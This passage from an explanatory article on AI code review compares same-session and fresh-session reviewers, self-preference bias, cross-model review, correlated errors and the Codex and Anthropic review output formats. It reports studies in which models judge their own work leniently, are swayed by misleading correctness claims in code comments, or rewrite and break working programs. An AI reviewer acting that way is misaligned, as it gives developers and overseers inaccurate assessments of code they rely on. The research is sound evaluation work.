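Even the surviving result needs some caution. The artifacts and the same-session reviews were in Korean, while the fresh reviews were in English, which may be the model's stronger language. However, the matching program compared findings with Korean descriptions of the errors, which could have lowered the English reviews' scores. Song also ran every review through a tool that starts an agent with its own context window, so the same-session conditions may not fully reproduce a real writing session.

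### Why the effect is larger on ratings than on findings

Khullar and colleagues found that models judge work clearly less well when they review it in the session that produced it, while Song found little or no loss from a single review in that session. Both results can be right, because the studies differ in several important ways.

The most important difference is probably the origin of the errors. In Khullar's study, the models judged their own mistakes. Song added the errors afterwards, so the writing conversation would have contained no reasoning in support of them. A model that had planned to exclude Saturdays and then found them counted as working days would have a reason to object. In this respect Song's planted errors resemble code by another author, and Khullar and colleagues found that most of the bias vanished when models judged other authors' code.

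The form of the answer may also matter. A model asked for a score can give an 8 out of 10 without examining each line, and one inflated score is enough to approve a bad patch. A request to list the problems presupposes that there are some, and the model has to identify each one it reports. If the bias mostly makes a model less willing to criticize its own work, asking it to find faults might counteract much of that bias.

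A decline from 0.99 is also easier to detect than one from 28%. All of Song's reviewers missed most of the planted errors, and with 30 artifacts and an approximate matching program, a real difference of a few points could easily go undetected. The p-value of 0.26 is therefore not evidence that the two arrangements are equally good.

A better experiment would combine the two designs. A model would write patches for real issues, and the tests would identify the broken ones. The same model would then list its findings in the old session and in a new one, with the same tools in both, and the researchers would count how often it named the fault that made the tests fail. Until someone runs this experiment, the case for a new session is strongest when the review ends in an approval. For a plain list of bugs, the main reason to use a new session is that starting one takes little effort.

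### What a fresh reviewer loses

A new session also discards information, and the loss is sometimes large. Farrag (2026), in *The Elephant-Goldfish Model for software design review*, measured this loss with design documents, which describe a program before anyone writes it. The November study covers documents instead of code, but it isolates what a reviewer gains from the conversation.

Farrag took 47 public design documents and had a model plant nine defects in each. Another model session wrote a conversation in which a developer and an assistant could have drafted the document. Every review took place in a new session, with the same Claude Opus model. Some reviewers received only the document. Others also received the conversation, presented as their own earlier exchange. The results depended heavily on the kind of defect:

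| Defect | Document only | Document and conversation |
|---|---|---|
| An agreed decision is missing from the document | 62.4% | 94.8% |
| The document contradicts something agreed only in the conversation | 0.2% | 98.3% |
| The document is wrong or inconsistent on its own terms | 88.4% | 87.5% |

In one document, the developer had asked for pending chat commands to expire after 60 seconds, but the design gave them five minutes. The document was clear, but a reviewer could not tell from reading it that five minutes was wrong. The 0.2% is partly a result of the study's design, because Farrag discarded any defect of this type that a reviewer could spot from the document alone. The figures for missing decisions are more informative, because some omissions leave a gap that an attentive reader notices.

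Repeating the review in another new session found little of what earlier reviews had missed. In a reanalysis of 140 missing decisions that two fresh reviews had overlooked, a third fresh review found 11, while a reviewer with the conversation found 121. The third fresh reviewer lacked the same information as the first two.

For defects that both reviewers could see, the conversation made almost no difference, even though the prompt presented it as the reviewer's own. This is some evidence against a strong anchoring effect, but it doesn't contradict Khullar and colleagues, because the defects were again planted and the model had not really taken part in the conversation.

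Farrag also tested 15 of the documents with conversations of 10,000 to 11,000 words instead of the usual 2,000 or so. The important agreements were still mentioned only once. The share of missing decisions found fell by 4.4 percentage points, which could be due to chance. So a reviewer can find a clearly stated agreement in a fairly long text. But these conversations were still much shorter than the sessions Song describes, and they contained none of the file listings and command output that fill a coding agent's context. How much length harms a review at the end of a full working day is still unknown.

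In Farrag's conversations, the extra agreements recorded what the developer wanted, so a reviewer could rely on them. A real coding session also contains the author's beliefs about the code, and some of those are false, like the claim about other files in the free-shipping example.

### How the author's claims sway a reviewer

A reviewer in a new session can still receive the author's opinion through the PR's description, comments in the code or a summary from the agent that wrote the code. When code includes a statement that it is correct, the model may check the logic only superficially or not at all, which *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (2025) calls self-declared correctness bias. A misleading description of what the code does can have a similar effect.

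Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, measured how much such context matters when models look for security flaws. They showed eight models the same pieces of code, in three programming languages, and varied only the words around them. One version was reassuring and the other alarming. They tested three types of context:

- The task was either to verify that the code met security standards or to identify threats.
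- An earlier analysis had marked the code as safe or as vulnerable.
- The author was either an eminent security engineer or a newly hired junior developer.

The researchers compared how often the models flagged vulnerable and safe code in the two versions. The average shift was 33.2% for the wording of the task, 23.5% for the earlier verdict and 18.4% for the author's reputation. All eight models were susceptible, although a few became more suspicious after a reassuring cue about the author or an earlier verdict. The models' judgements were generally 1.3 to 2 times as sensitive to context for flaws that require understanding what the code does as for flaws with a recognisable pattern.

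Shahriar and colleagues found that alarming context did not make the models better at finding flaws. The models flagged more vulnerable code, but also more safe code, and their flags were no more trustworthy. In an invented example, a model reviews 100 vulnerable functions and 100 safe ones. With a reassuring prompt, it flags 50 of the vulnerable functions and 40 of the safe ones, so its precision is 50/90, or 56%. With an alarming prompt, it flags 80 and 70, so its precision is 80/150, or 53%. Recall rises by 30 percentage points, but precision does not improve. In the study, a model often changed its verdict from safe to vulnerable without identifying the actual flaw.

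A common piece of advice is to tell the reviewer that the code is probably bad. A team that does so will get more findings and may feel better protected, but it may only have lowered the reviewer's threshold for reporting a problem.

The size of the effect varies greatly between models. In *When AI Agrees Too Much* (Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o-mini's detection rate fell from 97.2% under a neutral prompt to 3.6% when the prompt asserted that the vulnerable code was free of a particular type of flaw. Claude Opus 4.5's rate fell only from 95.7% to 88.8%. GPT-4o-mini's starting rate is weak evidence that it can recognize the flaw, since under the neutral prompt it also flagged 96.8% of the files in which developers had already fixed it.

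*Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises further work, including an experiment by Thornton in which misleading comments had no significant effect on frontier models. That experiment had only 100 samples, so it could have missed a modest effect, but newer models may well be harder to sway with a bare assertion. The experiment by Shahriar and colleagues also made the task harder for the models by limiting their explanations to ten words. A reviewer that can search the repository and run the program has better ways to settle a doubt than trusting the author's reputation.

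### What to pass on to the reviewer

These results conflict only if the author's account is treated as a single thing. It contains at least two kinds of information. One is what the code should do, which a reviewer usually can't work out from the code. Another is the claim that the code does it, which the reviewer is supposed to check.

Statements of intent are worth passing on to the reviewer, preferably in the user's own words, because the writing model may have misunderstood them. In Song's experiment, adding the original request did not improve the review, but a reader could recognise most of the planted errors without it. Farrag's timeout is an example of an error that lies in the difference between the request and the result, so a reviewer needs the request to find it.

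Models can misjudge code even when the requirement is clear. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) examined models that judged, without running any tests, whether code met a stated requirement. It found systematic errors when the models also had to explain their judgement and propose a fix. Farrag cites related work by Jin and Chen in which reviewers rejected correct implementations and running the code helped to check their judgements.

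It is better to leave out claims about correctness, or to turn them into something the reviewer can check. According to *Trusting the Tool*, one study of misleading comments found that separating the code from unverifiable claims protected a model better than telling it to distrust them. Another study, of poorly structured code, found that models accepted false premises in the prompt unless the prompt asked them to reason from the evidence first. "All tests pass" is only the author's opinion until the reviewer runs the tests. Even then, the tests may be based on the author's assumptions, as they were in the shop.

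OpenAI's review recipe omits the PR's description, which keeps out the author's claims but also the author's reasons. For the sort by rating, a useful note to a fresh reviewer might be: "Customers should be able to sort the product list by average rating, highest first. This must work for every product in the catalogue." The note leaves out that the writing agent considered the change simple and that its three-product test passed. Its second sentence gives the reviewer a reason to search the catalogue, where it finds the products without ratings.

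## Reviewing with the same model or a different one

A reviewer in a new session doesn't see the conversation in which the code was written, but if it runs on the same model, it still has the same training. Some teams therefore give the review to a different model. This could help because the other model is a better reviewer, or because it misses different problems. If it is better, a team should use it for every review, including reviews of code that it wrote itself. If it misses different problems, it may be worth adding even if it is a slightly weaker reviewer.

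Most experiments confound skill with difference. Suppose model A writes some code, and A finds 40% of the bugs in it while model B finds 60%. B may be more skilled, or A may be especially likely to overlook the kinds of mistakes it makes. More reviews of A's code can't settle this. Both models have to write and both have to review, which allows the following calculation:

benefit of crossing = (A reviews B + B reviews A) − (A reviews A + B reviews B)

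The benefit of crossing two models is the sum of their bug-finding rates when each reviews the other's code, minus the sum when each reviews its own. Each model writes once and reviews once in both sums, so differences in skill cancel out. Suppose A finds 40% of the bugs in its own code and 50% of those in B's, while B finds 60% of the bugs in A's code and 70% of those in its own. The benefit is (50 + 60) − (40 + 70) = 0, and B's lead comes entirely from skill. If B finds only 50% of the bugs in its own code, the benefit is (50 + 60) − (40 + 50) = 20 points, and crossing the models helps regardless of which one is better.

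### Claude and GPT-5.5 in every pairing

*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested all the pairings that this calculation needs. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 each wrote a solution to 116 medium and hard problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of recent programming-contest problems with hidden tests. Each model then reviewed both sets of drafts. The reviewer received the problem and the draft but could not run code. It had to return a complete program, either the original draft or a corrected version, and the hidden tests scored the result.

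| Writer | Reviewer | Programs that passed | Pass rate | Wrong drafts fixed | Right drafts broken | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | None | 106 | 91.4% | – | – | $0.23 |
| Claude | Claude | 106 | 91.4% | 3 | 3 | $0.39 |
| Claude | GPT-5.5 | 96 | 82.8% | 3 | 13 | $0.38 |
| GPT-5.5 | None | 83 | 71.6% | – | – | $0.19 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 98 | 84.5% | 21 | 6 | $0.31 |
| GPT-5.5 | Claude | 104 | 89.7% | 26 | 5 | $0.44 |

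Both reviewers significantly improved GPT-5.5's drafts. GPT-5.5 significantly worsened Claude's drafts, although the evidence for this is weaker (p = 0.046 after correction for multiple comparisons). The two mixed pairs did not differ significantly (104 passes against 96).

Xiang and colleagues conclude that Claude should review GPT-5.5 and not the reverse, but their results give no sign that mixing models helped. The two mixed pairs passed 104 + 96 = 200 tasks, and the two same-model pairs passed 106 + 98 = 204. Each total includes each model once as writer and once as reviewer, so differences in skill cancel out. Claude was the better reviewer of both models' drafts, by 6 tasks on GPT-5.5's and by 10 on its own. The calculation is crude, because Claude's drafts contained only ten failures and left any reviewer little room to gain. Xiang and colleagues similarly say that their design can't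 fully separate the direction of review from the gap between the two models.

The best pairing did not beat Claude alone, which passed 106 tasks at about half the cost. On these problems, a team with access to both models would do best to let Claude write the code and skip this kind of review.

It is also doubtful how much of this was reviewing. A reviewer that has the problem statement and must return a whole program can ignore the draft and solve the task from scratch, in which case it would do about as well as it does alone. Claude passed 106 tasks alone and 104 when reviewing GPT-5.5's drafts, which is what we would expect if it had ignored them. GPT-5.5 seems to have used the drafts, since it passed 83 tasks alone, 98 when reviewing its own drafts and 96 when reviewing Claude's. But it would have passed 106 by returning Claude's drafts unchanged.

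At least one of Claude's 26 fixes corrected formatting rather than the program's logic. GPT-5.5 had wrapped its solution in marks that the evaluator couldn't parse, and Claude removed them. Xiang and colleagues describe only a few cases in detail, so it isn't clear how many other fixes were like this.

### When a rewriting review pays off

A review that replaces the draft can do harm as well as good. It helps only if the wrong drafts it fixes outnumber the right drafts it breaks. Let a be the share of drafts that are right to begin with, f the share of wrong drafts that the reviewer fixes, and b the share of right drafts that it breaks. Then

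change in pass rate = (1 − a) × f − a × b

GPT-5.5 wrote 33 wrong drafts and 83 right ones. When reviewing these drafts, Claude fixed 26 of the 33 (79%) and broke 5 of the 83 (6%), for a net gain of 21 tasks. When the roles were reversed, Claude wrote 10 wrong drafts and 106 right ones. GPT-5.5 fixed 3 of the 10 (30%) and broke 13 of the 106 (12%), for a net loss of 10 tasks, and the net loss would have been 3 even if it had fixed all 10 wrong drafts.

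The break-even point depends on the writer as much as on the reviewer. Rearranging the formula shows that a review helps when

f / b > a / (1 − a)

Claude's rates on GPT-5.5's drafts give f / b ≈ 13. A reviewer with these rates breaks even when about 93% of the drafts are correct (a ≈ 0.93), and does net harm when more of them are. The actual break-even point is probably lower, because the mistakes left in a good writer's drafts tend to be harder to fix. As writers improve, a reviewer must therefore get much better at leaving correct code alone.

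Claude and GPT-5.5 each fixed three of the ten failures in Claude's drafts, but Claude broke 3 working programs and GPT-5.5 broke 13. In one case GPT-5.5 discarded a working method for calculating a running median and wrote a new one that failed the tests. From the cases they read, Xiang and colleagues suspect that helpful reviews repair one detail while harmful ones rewrite the program, but they did not count the rewrites. The prompt may also have contributed to the damage, since it made the reviewer produce a program every time. They suggest having the reviewer first decide whether to intervene.

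The rule doesn't apply directly to a review that returns a list of findings. A false finding wastes the developer's time but doesn't change the code unless someone acts on it. A team with good tests can also run them after a rewrite and reject the new version if it fails, a safeguard Xiang's reviewers didn't have.

### Whether models prefer their own work

Using a different model as the reviewer may help, partly because of self-preference, a model's tendency to favour its own work over equally good work by others. Unlike self-attribution bias, self-preference can appear even when a model compares two unlabelled answers in a new session.

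In an influential early study, *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) found that models rated their own summaries higher than other texts that people judged equally good. The three models they tested could also tell their own text from other text more than half the time. When the researchers changed this ability through further training, the preference grew or shrank with it.

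A summary has no single right answer, so it is hard to prove that a model was wrong to prefer its own. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, used tasks with checkable answers, including MBPP+, a set of short Python problems with tests. Eleven models each compared their own answers with those of seven others, without being told which model wrote which answer. The models that wrote better code were also better judges of code, with a correlation of 0.90. When strong models preferred their own answers, those answers were usually better.

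The exceptions, where a model's own program was wrong and the other was right, matter most for code review. In these cases, the large models still chose their own program about 50% to 75% of the time, though less often when they wrote out their reasoning before giving a verdict.

A model that wrote a wrong program may have misunderstood the problem, and it might then choose a wrong program no matter who wrote it, which would look like self-preference. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) added a control for this that earlier methods lacked. It replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question and measured how likely the judge was to vote for that one. On average, the control accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference that earlier methods had measured. On the Python problems, judges favoured their own wrong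 code over other models' wrong code by about 10 percentage points at most, and several showed no extra preference at all. With the control, reasoning before the verdict no longer helped consistently.

Most of the apparent self-preference on code was therefore poor judgement on problems that the judge couldn't solve. A team choosing a reviewer may find it more useful to check whether the second model can solve the problems that the first one got wrong.

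Roytburg's judges were mostly models from 2024, but newer ones still show the basic pattern, at least in medicine. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.7 Flash, ranked one another's answers to medical questions. Each placed its own answers higher than the other judges did, by an average of 1.22 positions out of eight. This figure would also include cases in which a judge missed a mistake because it had made the same one.

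Hiding the author's name may remove some of the bias. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), ten models judged selections from a shared list of story constraints, so the selections carried no trace of anyone's writing style. Self-preference disappeared when the judges didn't know who had made a selection. Scores rose when a label credited the selection to the judge and fell when it credited another model, whether or not the label was true. Khullar and colleagues found much smaller effects when they labelled code patches, but leaving out the author's name has no downside.

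### Whether different models make the same mistakes

An impartial reviewer can still approve a wrong program because it would have made the same mistake. Two models have correlated errors when they make mistakes together more often than they would by chance. A second model adds less to the review when this correlation is stronger.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. They tested more than 350 models, mainly on multiple-choice questions. On one public leaderboard, with three wrong options per question, the two models' wrong answers matched 60% of the time, against 33% for random guesses. On another, where most questions had nine wrong options, they matched 42% of the time, against 13% for random guesses.

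Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers somewhat more often, and so did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them. This makes it harder to find two reviewers that are both excellent and independent. Kim and colleagues also showed that when one model grades another, the judge marks a wrong answer correct if it chose the same one itself. This makes weaker models look better than they are, especially those from the company that built the judge.

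Programs written by different models also fail on the same inputs, even though a program can go wrong in many more ways than a multiple-choice answer. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated a 1986 experiment in which 27 programmers independently implemented the same specification for a missile-defence system. This time coding agents wrote the programs, using 23 models and three programming languages. The 48 programs that passed an initial screening then ran on a million random inputs.

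If the failures had been independent, at least two programs should have failed together on about 115 inputs, but this happened on 429. Of the pairs of programs by different agents where both had failures, more than half failed on exactly the same inputs.

Many of the shared failures came from one geometric mistake. The specification requires checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, which depends on the smallest circle that encloses them. Several agents instead calculated the circle that passes through all three points. When the points are almost in a line, that circle can be enormous, even though a small one would enclose them. A reviewer with the same misconception would probably miss the error.

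A second model helps less when its errors correlate with the first model's, but it still helps. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models solve 224 programming problems and combined their programs by majority vote. Groups of five raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which is 44% of the gain that independent failures would have produced. When all the programs in a group came from one model, voting achieved less than 30% of the possible gain. The study tested voting rather than reviewing, but its results suggest that different models fail together less often than copies of one model do.

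### Two reviews by one model or by two

Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, tested the idea on reviews. The October study reuses the 30 artifacts and 150 planted errors from *Cross-Context Review*, all written by Claude Opus 4.6. To the four earlier conditions, Song added three outside reviewers, each with and without the original request. With 90 sessions in each of the ten conditions, there were 900 in total. Two conditions are the same-session reviews described earlier. The other eight took place in new sessions and had these F1 scores:

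| Reviewer | With the original request | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.8% | 28.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 32.3% | 32.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 26.8% | 29.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24.0% | 27.0% |

No outside reviewer differed significantly from Claude reviewing its own work in a new session, although this doesn't show that they are equally good. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the cheapest of the four, was no better than Claude in any condition that withheld the request, so using a different model doesn't necessarily improve the review.

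Together, one Claude review and one GPT-5.4 review, both without the request, matched 85 of the 150 planted errors (56.7%). Two Claude reviews matched 64 (42.7%), a significant difference (p = 0.006). The first Claude review found 56 errors by itself. A second Claude review added 8, while the GPT-5.4 review added 29.

This is good evidence for adding GPT-5.4, but much of the benefit may come from GPT-5.4's skill as a reviewer rather than from mixing models. The single GPT-5.4 review found 64 errors, as many as the two Claude reviews combined. A fairer comparison is between the mixed pair and two GPT-5.4 reviews. On the 29 artifacts where both were available, the mixed pair matched 82 of 145 errors and the two GPT-5.4 reviews matched 76. The difference was not significant (p = 0.18), so the study doesn't show that mixing models beats using the stronger reviewer twice.

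Song also measured how far the reviews overlapped, by dividing the number of errors that both reviews found by the number that at least one of them found. The main Claude and GPT-5.4 reviews overlapped by 41.2% (35/85). Averaged over all the available runs, two Claude reviews overlapped by 52.2%. Claude's reviews overlapped with those of the outside models by 36.5% to 46.1%, depending on the model. Claude's reviews in a new session and in the original one overlapped by 59.9%. Changing the model seems to affect which errors a reviewer finds more than changing the session does. However, a reviewer that finds fewer errors will also tend to overlap less, which may explain the 36.5% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

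The two models still tended to miss the same errors. If the 56 errors Claude found and the 64 GPT-5.4 found had been independent, the pair should have found about 96 errors instead of 85. Some planted errors were probably hard for any model. Adding Gemini 2.5 Pro as a third reviewer raised the share of errors found by only 1.3 percentage points.

Withholding the original request changed the F1 score by −0.2 points for GPT-5.4, +2.2 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and +3.0 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Song suggests that a reviewer without a list of requirements has to judge the work on its own merits. But Song did not test these differences for significance, and they depend partly on excluding 14 failed sessions. If those sessions count as reviews with no findings, the changes become +0.9, +2.2 and +0.9 points. These gains are small, and a reviewer without the request cannot recognise some errors.

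Only 10 of the 30 artifacts are code, and on those Claude had the highest F1 score, 40.7% against 37.2% for GPT-5.4 with the request. GPT-5.4 found slightly more of the planted errors in code but raised more false alarms. The outside models' advantage came mostly from technical documents, where all six of their conditions beat all four of Claude's. Song doesn't test the difference on code, and ten artifacts are too few to show that a model is the best reviewer of its own programs. Still, the code results make it risky to apply the 85-to-64 result to an ordinary pull request.

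An outside reviewer can also introduce false alarms. Using automatic classification, Song attributed 187 of the outside models' 1,995 false alarms to gaps in the models' training. Most of these were reports that a feature or tool mentioned in the work did not exist.

The study has other weaknesses. Song calls the Claude reviews unverified because they could not be checked against raw output. The three available Claude runs found 56, 37 and 29 errors, and the main figures come from the run that found 56. Using the best run probably didn't create the gap between mixed and same-model pairs, since the gap is similar for the worst combinations of runs (44.7% for a mixed pair and 30.0% for two Claude reviews). Song also reanalysed published results from another benchmark of model-written answers, where the mixed pair found only 0.5 percentage points more errors, a difference that chance could easily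 explain.

### Separating skill from difference

The strongest evidence that difference matters comes from outside code. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested 37 models on nine sets of problems in mathematics, logic and general knowledge. Models checked their own solutions, solutions from their own family (such as other sizes of Llama) and solutions from other families. The researchers measured

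verifier gain = share of accepted solutions that are right − share of all solutions that are right

Suppose 60 of 100 solutions are right, and a verifier accepts 54 of those and 12 of the 40 wrong ones. Of the 66 accepted solutions, 82% are right, a gain of 22 percentage points over the original 60%. If the verifier accepts 24 of the wrong ones instead, the gain falls to 9 points.

Gains from checking were largest when the verifier and solver came from different model families and smallest when a model checked itself. The more a verifier's own solutions resembled the solver's, the more wrong answers it accepted. Training for reasoning made the two Qwen families in the comparison better at checking other families' work and less useful for checking their own. Lu and colleagues found one likely reason, which is that some models already check their work while solving the problem, leaving little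 for a second check by the same model to catch. Qwen3 did this in 96% of its outputs and DeepSeek's models in 73%, against 1% to 2% for older models. Xiang and colleagues offer the same explanation for why Claude, which took more than twice as long as GPT-5.5 to write a draft, gained nothing from reviewing it.

Differences in skill could still partly explain these results. When a strong verifier checks models from other families, many of them are weaker solvers, whose mistakes may be easier to spot.

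In August 2026, the blog clementzach published a small experiment that tried to separate the effect of a model reviewing its own code from differences in skill between models. GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, two inexpensive models, wrote solutions to about 400 MBPP+ problems and reviewed both their own code and each other's. The analysis had separate terms for the writer, the reviewer and whether the two were the same model. After this adjustment for skill, the odds of detecting a real bug were about 32% lower when a model reviewed its own code (p = 0.001). A team that switches models for review would hope to avoid this drop.

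The estimate is fragile. The post reports an overall recall of 12.1%, but its statistical model implies that reviewers detected roughly 30% of the bugs, and the post does not explain the discrepancy. It also covers only two language models, which reviewed short, self-contained functions without tools.

Better detection did not lead to better code either. After the reviewers fixed the bugs they reported, programs were about as likely to be wrong whether the writer and reviewer were the same model or different ones (p = 0.87). But using GPT-5.6 Luna as the reviewer lowered the odds of an error in the final program by about 21%, after adjusting for which model wrote it.

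## The findings and the verdict

Xiang and colleagues asked their reviewers to return a corrected program instead of comments, and the reviewers broke some programs that had worked. Codex's reviewer returns findings and a verdict, and does not change the code. The developer can then act on one finding and dismiss another, which is harder when a rewritten file mixes a good repair with several needless edits. Some repairs also depend on a decision the developer should make, such as where the shop should list products without ratings.

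The findings point the author to particular lines. The verdict sums up the review in one judgement, which a person can use to decide which of twenty open PRs to look at first, or a script can use to block a merge. Ordinary software can process the findings and the verdict only if both follow a fixed format.

### The Codex schema

OpenAI's recipe for running Codex reviews includes a schema, a machine-readable description of the form that the answer must take. The answer is in JSON, a common text format made of named fields. Suppose the shop introduces coupons with this change:

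```diff
 def total_to_pay(total, coupon):
-    return total
+    return total - coupon.amount
```

A coupon can be worth more than the order. A reviewer that noticed this might return:

```json
{
  "findings": [
    {
      "title": "Large coupon makes the total negative",
      "body": "A coupon of 20 on an order of 15 gives -5. The payment service rejects negative amounts, so the customer cannot check out.",
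      "confidence_score": 0.93,
      "priority": 1,
      "code_location": {
        "absolute_file_path": "/repo/shop/cart.py",
        "line_range": { "start": 42, "end": 42 }
      }
    }
  ],
  "overall_correctness": "patch is incorrect",
  "overall_explanation": "Some valid coupons stop customers from paying.",
  "overall_confidence_score": 0.9
}
```

Each finding has five fields:

- `title` is a headline of at most 80 characters.
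- `body` is the explanation. The schema only requires some text here, but a good explanation includes an input that triggers the fault, so the developer can try it.
- `confidence_score` is a number from 0 to 1 for how sure the model is of the finding.
- `priority` is a whole number from 0, the most urgent, to 3. It is separate from confidence, since a model can be almost certain of a trivial bug and only suspect a disastrous one.
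- `code_location` contains the file's path and the first and last line of the code in question.

The other three fields apply to the whole change. `overall_correctness` is the verdict and must be either "patch is correct" or "patch is incorrect", so a reviewer can express doubt only through `overall_confidence_score`. `overall_explanation` gives the reasons.

The schema restricts only the form of the answer, so a model can't report a confidence of 1.4 but can still report a bug that doesn't exist with a confidence of 0.93.

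A short script then turns the JSON into comments. For each finding, it joins the title, explanation, confidence and priority into one text and attaches it to the right lines of the PR. The developer would see this beside line 42:

```text
Large coupon makes the total negative

A coupon of 20 on an order of 15 gives -5. The payment service
rejects negative amounts, so the customer cannot check out.

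Confidence: 0.93
Priority: P1
```

The script also posts a general comment with the verdict, its confidence and its explanation. It doesn't approve or block the PR. It posts findings whether their confidence is 0.1 or 0.9, so a team that wants a filter has to add one. On GitHub, OpenAI's hosted service posts only findings with priority 0 or 1. It would post the coupon bug but omit a priority 2 bug, even one with high confidence.

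The details vary even within OpenAI's recipe. The version for GitLab, another code-hosting site, has no priority field and accepts any text as the verdict, so software written for one version may fail with the other.

### Anthropic's format

Anthropic's hosted reviewer also posts a summary and comments on particular lines, but gives no verdict on the change. Its documentation, *Code Review*, describes three labels for findings. "Important" means a bug to fix before merging, "Nit" means a minor issue, and "Pre-existing" means a bug that was already in the code before the change.

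| | OpenAI's GitHub recipe | Anthropic's Code Review |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | Priority 0 to 3 | Important, Nit or Pre-existing |
| Doubtful findings | A confidence score on each | A separate step checks candidates and removes false alarms |
| Bugs older than the change | Left out | Reported with their own label |
| Overall result | Correct or incorrect, with a confidence score | A count of findings at each severity |

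Each finding has an expandable section that explains why the model raised the finding and how the model checked it. This is probably more useful to a developer than an unexplained score such as 0.93, because the developer can judge the model's reasoning.

The check that Anthropic's service adds to a PR always ends as "neutral", so it never blocks a merge, and approval is left to people. A team that wants to block merges automatically can have its own script read the finding counts and stop the merge if there are any Important findings. The team then sets the rule and anyone can read it, whereas a model's verdict on the same findings may vary between runs.

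### When a finding is worth raising

The value rule by Trębacz and colleagues, described earlier, weighs the time a finding might save against the time it might waste. It also implies a minimum confidence. Let p be the probability that the finding is right, S the cost it saves if it is, V the cost of checking it, and F the extra cost of a false alarm. The finding is worth raising when

p × S − V − (1 − p) × F > 0

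Collecting the terms that contain p gives

p × (S + F) > V + F

p > (V + F) / (S + F)

Suppose catching a real bug would save the team 60 minutes, checking the comment takes 5, and a false alarm wastes another 10. The threshold is (5 + 10) / (60 + 10), or about 21%, so the reviewer should mention a possible bug that clears it, even if the finding is probably wrong. If the finding would save only 5 minutes, the threshold is 15/15, or 100%. Even a finding that is certain to be right would only break even, so the comment is never worth making. Trębacz and colleagues give the example of a typo in a comment in someone's personal research notebook.

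The threshold also depends on how the reviewer presents the finding. If the explanation includes an input that makes the program fail, checking the finding might take 1 minute instead of 5. The threshold for the 60-minute bug then drops to 11/70, or about 16%, so the reviewer can reasonably report less certain findings.

The rule simplifies by treating each finding separately. The tenth false alarm in a week probably does more harm than the first, because by then the developer may have stopped reading the comments.

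### Trading precision against recall

A higher threshold usually raises precision and lowers recall, but no threshold can recover a bug that the model never suspected. Suppose a reviewer suspects five bugs, with accurate probabilities of 90%, 80%, 50%, 30% and 10%. On average, 2.6 of the five are real. If each real bug would waste 60 minutes, the reviewer should report everything above 21%. That gives four findings, of which 2.5 are real on average, so the expected precision is about 63% and the report covers 96% of the real bugs among the suspects. If each bug would waste only 15 minutes, the threshold rises to 60%. The reviewer then reports two findings, precision rises to 85%, and coverage falls to 65%.

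Some tools let users adjust this trade-off. Anthropic's command for reviewing code locally lets the user choose an effort level. At low and medium effort, the review includes only the findings the model is most confident in, while higher levels cover more and may include doubtful ones. For the hosted service, a team can write its own rules, such as a limit of five nits per review, in a file called REVIEW.md.

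A tool can score well on one side of this trade-off and badly on the other. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tested reviewers on 174 PRs that each contained a known defect. Model judges rated 78.0% of the comments by Gemini Code Assist, Google's commercial reviewer, as useful, but the tool found only 8.1% of the known defects. "Useful" is a looser standard than precision because it includes sound suggestions about style. Still, a team that judged the tool only by the quality of its comments would have had no reason to suspect that it missed most of the defects.

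### When the findings and the verdict disagree

A review can list non-blocking problems, such as a misleading error message, and still conclude that the patch is correct. According to an undated page on Codex, also titled *Code Review*, "patch is correct" means that the reviewer found no blocking issues.

Several doubtful findings can also justify a fairly confident verdict that the patch is incorrect. If a reviewer reports three serious bugs with a confidence of 0.5 each, and the bugs are independent, the chance that at least one is real is 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%.

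Other disagreements are plain errors. OpenAI's schema allows an empty list of findings with the verdict "patch is incorrect", or a bug of priority 0 with the verdict "patch is correct". Jin and Chen, in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, looked for such contradictions in answers to prompts that asked for a yes-or-no verdict and an explanation. GPT-4o, which also judged consistency, contradicted itself 61 times, and in 93% of these cases it rejected the code despite a favourable explanation. Gemini 2.0 Flash contradicted itself 147 times, and in 88% of these cases it accepted the code while describing faults in it. Contradictions were uncommon, since each model had reviewed more than 1,400 programs under two such prompts, but a script that reads only the verdict would have missed all of them.

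The order of the fields might matter too. The GitHub version of OpenAI's schema lists the findings before the verdict, and the GitLab version lists the verdict first. A model that follows the GitLab order writes its verdict before any findings, unless it has already worked through the code in its reasoning. It is an open question whether this makes the verdict contradict the findings more often. A script can easily send contradictory reviews to a person to check.

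### What an empty list means

When Codex returns no findings, OpenAI's script skips the line comments and posts only the general one. The code may still have bugs, even though the review appears to the developer to have found no problems. The model may have missed a bug, or detected a possible one and left it out as too uncertain or too minor.

An empty list of findings is still some evidence that a change is correct. Suppose 20 of 100 changes contain a bug. A reviewer reports the bug in 14 of these and raises a false alarm on 8 of the 80 correct changes. It returns an empty list for the remaining 78 changes, 6 of which, or about 8%, contain a bug. An empty list therefore lowers the chance of a bug from 20% to about 8%, which is useful but far from a guarantee. The example's 70% detection rate is invented, but it is close to the best result in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*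 (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026), where the strongest reviewer caught 71.9% of known bugs in open-source projects within its first five comments.

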